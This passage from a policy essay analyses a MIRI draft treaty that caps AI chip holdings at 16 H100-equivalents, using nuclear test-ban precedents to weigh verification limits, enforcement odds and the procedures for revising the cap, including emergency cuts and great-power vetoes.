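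The appendix reduces this risk by phasing in only the search for chips. Everyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents has to report them to their own government on the first day, even though inspectors may not arrive for months. If the police find an unreported set a year later, the owner can't claim that the rule didn't apply to them yet. That seems better than lowering the legal limit in steps.

### Whether to write down a limit that nobody can fully check

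Nuclear arms control offers one model. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but exempted underground tests, which were hard to detect. For AI chips, the same approach would exempt every set of chips that inspectors cannot reliably find, which suggests a limit of 1,000 or more on Scher and colleagues' scale.

Leaving underground tests out of the 1963 test ban was tolerable because the ban still kept most of the fallout from American and Soviet tests out of the air, although both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A limit of 1,000 chips would achieve much less in the MIRI draft, because an owner with that many could complete a banned training run in 12 days.

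The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is closer to what MIRI proposes, because it limited something the other side could not measure exactly. It capped American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Scher and colleagues say it was meant to at least somewhat hinder the development of larger warheads. Foreign seismologists could only roughly estimate an explosion's size, and the two governments agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations. The United States later accused the Soviet Union of likely breaches, and the treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after the two sides agreed on better measurements. But both had promised in 1976 to respect the limit in the meantime, and neither resumed megaton tests.

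An imprecise limit can restrain governments, at least when large violations are obvious. Seismographs around the world would have detected a nuclear test ten times over the limit. Ten times the MIRI limit is 160 H100s, and Scher and colleagues are unsure that anyone would find a set of chips that size. The precedent therefore supports a limit in the thousands of chips much better than it supports a limit of 16.

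The better argument for setting a legal limit of 16 H100s is that police cannot get a warrant to look for chips that are legal to own, and a supplier who notices an odd order for them has nothing to report. A low limit also gives weak enforcers more time to find an illegal set. Suppose, for illustration, that the authorities have a 30% chance each year of finding a given illegal set. An owner with 17 H100s needs almost two years for a banned run, and the authorities would have about a 49% chance of finding the set before the run finished. With 100 H100s, the run takes 117 days and the chance is only 11%, unless larger sets are much easier to find.

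But a rule that other countries can't check invites accusations, as the 150-kiloton limit did. Washington and Beijing would each suspect the other of ignoring small clusters, and neither could prove its innocence. It would be sensible for each government to promise to enforce the limit of 16 at home, and for other countries to judge it by whether it had missed anything that a competent search ought to find, much as Plan A accepts a small percentage of untracked chips. At present that might mean sets of 1,000 or more. The text could also borrow the 1974 allowance for slight breaches, so that a laboratory's forgotten seventeenth chip didn't cause a diplomatic dispute. For ambiguous findings in between, Baker and colleagues suggest requesting clarification first and moving on to investigations, temporary pauses and partial penalties only if necessary.

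### Who can change the number

Baker and colleagues think violations that take a fixed amount of computing probably cannot be prevented indefinitely, because chips become faster and more numerous and methods become more efficient. They see verification mainly as a way to give societies time to prepare defences before new abilities spread. An agreement meant to last for decades needs a way to revise its limits.

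Under the MIRI draft, changes to the limit would ordinarily start with the Coalition Technical Body, which assesses the definition of a covered cluster and proposes revisions, drawing partly on tests of models trained under supervision. Each member of the Executive Council can veto a change. The Body "proposes" changes in one article but "may change" definitions in another, so it is unclear whether the United States and China would both have to approve a new limit or just not veto it.

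If waiting would pose a security risk, the Body's Director-General, acting alone, can immediately change the size of a covered cluster, the training limits or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and each Council member again has a veto. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years and can dismiss him or her.

Other governments have little say. They can recommend formal amendments, which the Council need not adopt, and attend a review conference every three years. If AI methods became three times as efficient each year despite the research ban, they would be 27 times as efficient by the first conference. Scher and colleagues accept that the interval between conferences may need to be shorter.

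#### A sudden advance in algorithms

If a laboratory outside the coalition published a method that cut the computation needed for training to a tenth, sixteen H100s could do in 73 days what used to take two years. To restore the two-year delay, the Director-General would have to lower the limit to 1.6 H100-equivalents, and could do so the same day.

In monitored data centres, an emergency cut in the training limits would work at once, because inspectors could stop runs. The cut in the holdings limit would do very little in 30 days. Governments get 120 days to compile the first register and then update it only every 90 days, so the emergency limit could expire before most of the newly covered owners had registered. At the end of the 30 days, someone who started a run on the day the method was published would be about two fifths of the way through it. If the method had cut the computation a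 hundredfold, the run would have finished in a week.

The Council would then have to decide. If either member refused, the limit would go back to 16, however strong the evidence. A government might refuse because its universities would have to give up their servers, or because it doubted that the other side would enforce the lower number. The draft does not say whether the Director-General could declare a second emergency when the first ran out.

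Negotiators could reverse the default, so that an emergency cut stayed in force until both members agreed to lift it. But then one official, with the support of one government, could leave thousands of people in violation of the law indefinitely. Scher and colleagues worry about overzealous officials who impose restrictions with little benefit. Extending the emergency period from 30 days to 120 would be a more modest fix that at least gave owners time to register before the rule expired.

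#### A request to raise the limit

Suppose that, two years into the agreement, Brazil asks to raise the limit from 16 to 64. Its universities cannot buy a new eight-chip server without exceeding the current limit, and its police have found few unregistered sets of chips and would rather concentrate on larger ones. The emergency power would not apply, because leaving the limit unchanged poses no security risk. Brazil would have to persuade the Body to propose the change, and either the United States or China could then veto it.

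The Body could judge one side of the case from its tests of supervised models, which would show whether a banned run in six months was still as worrying as it had seemed. It would know much less about the other side, because the draft includes no test of how well inspectors find small sets. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team looks for weaknesses in a verification system and another tries to fix them. In a simple version, a government would place a few dozen sets of known size around the country and see how many its own inspectors found. If they found almost none below 64, Brazil's argument would be much stronger.

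Even then, either Council member could veto the change without giving a reason. Scher and colleagues intend the veto to help the agreement withstand short-term pressure to relax its limits, but it could also block a lower limit when the evidence supports one.
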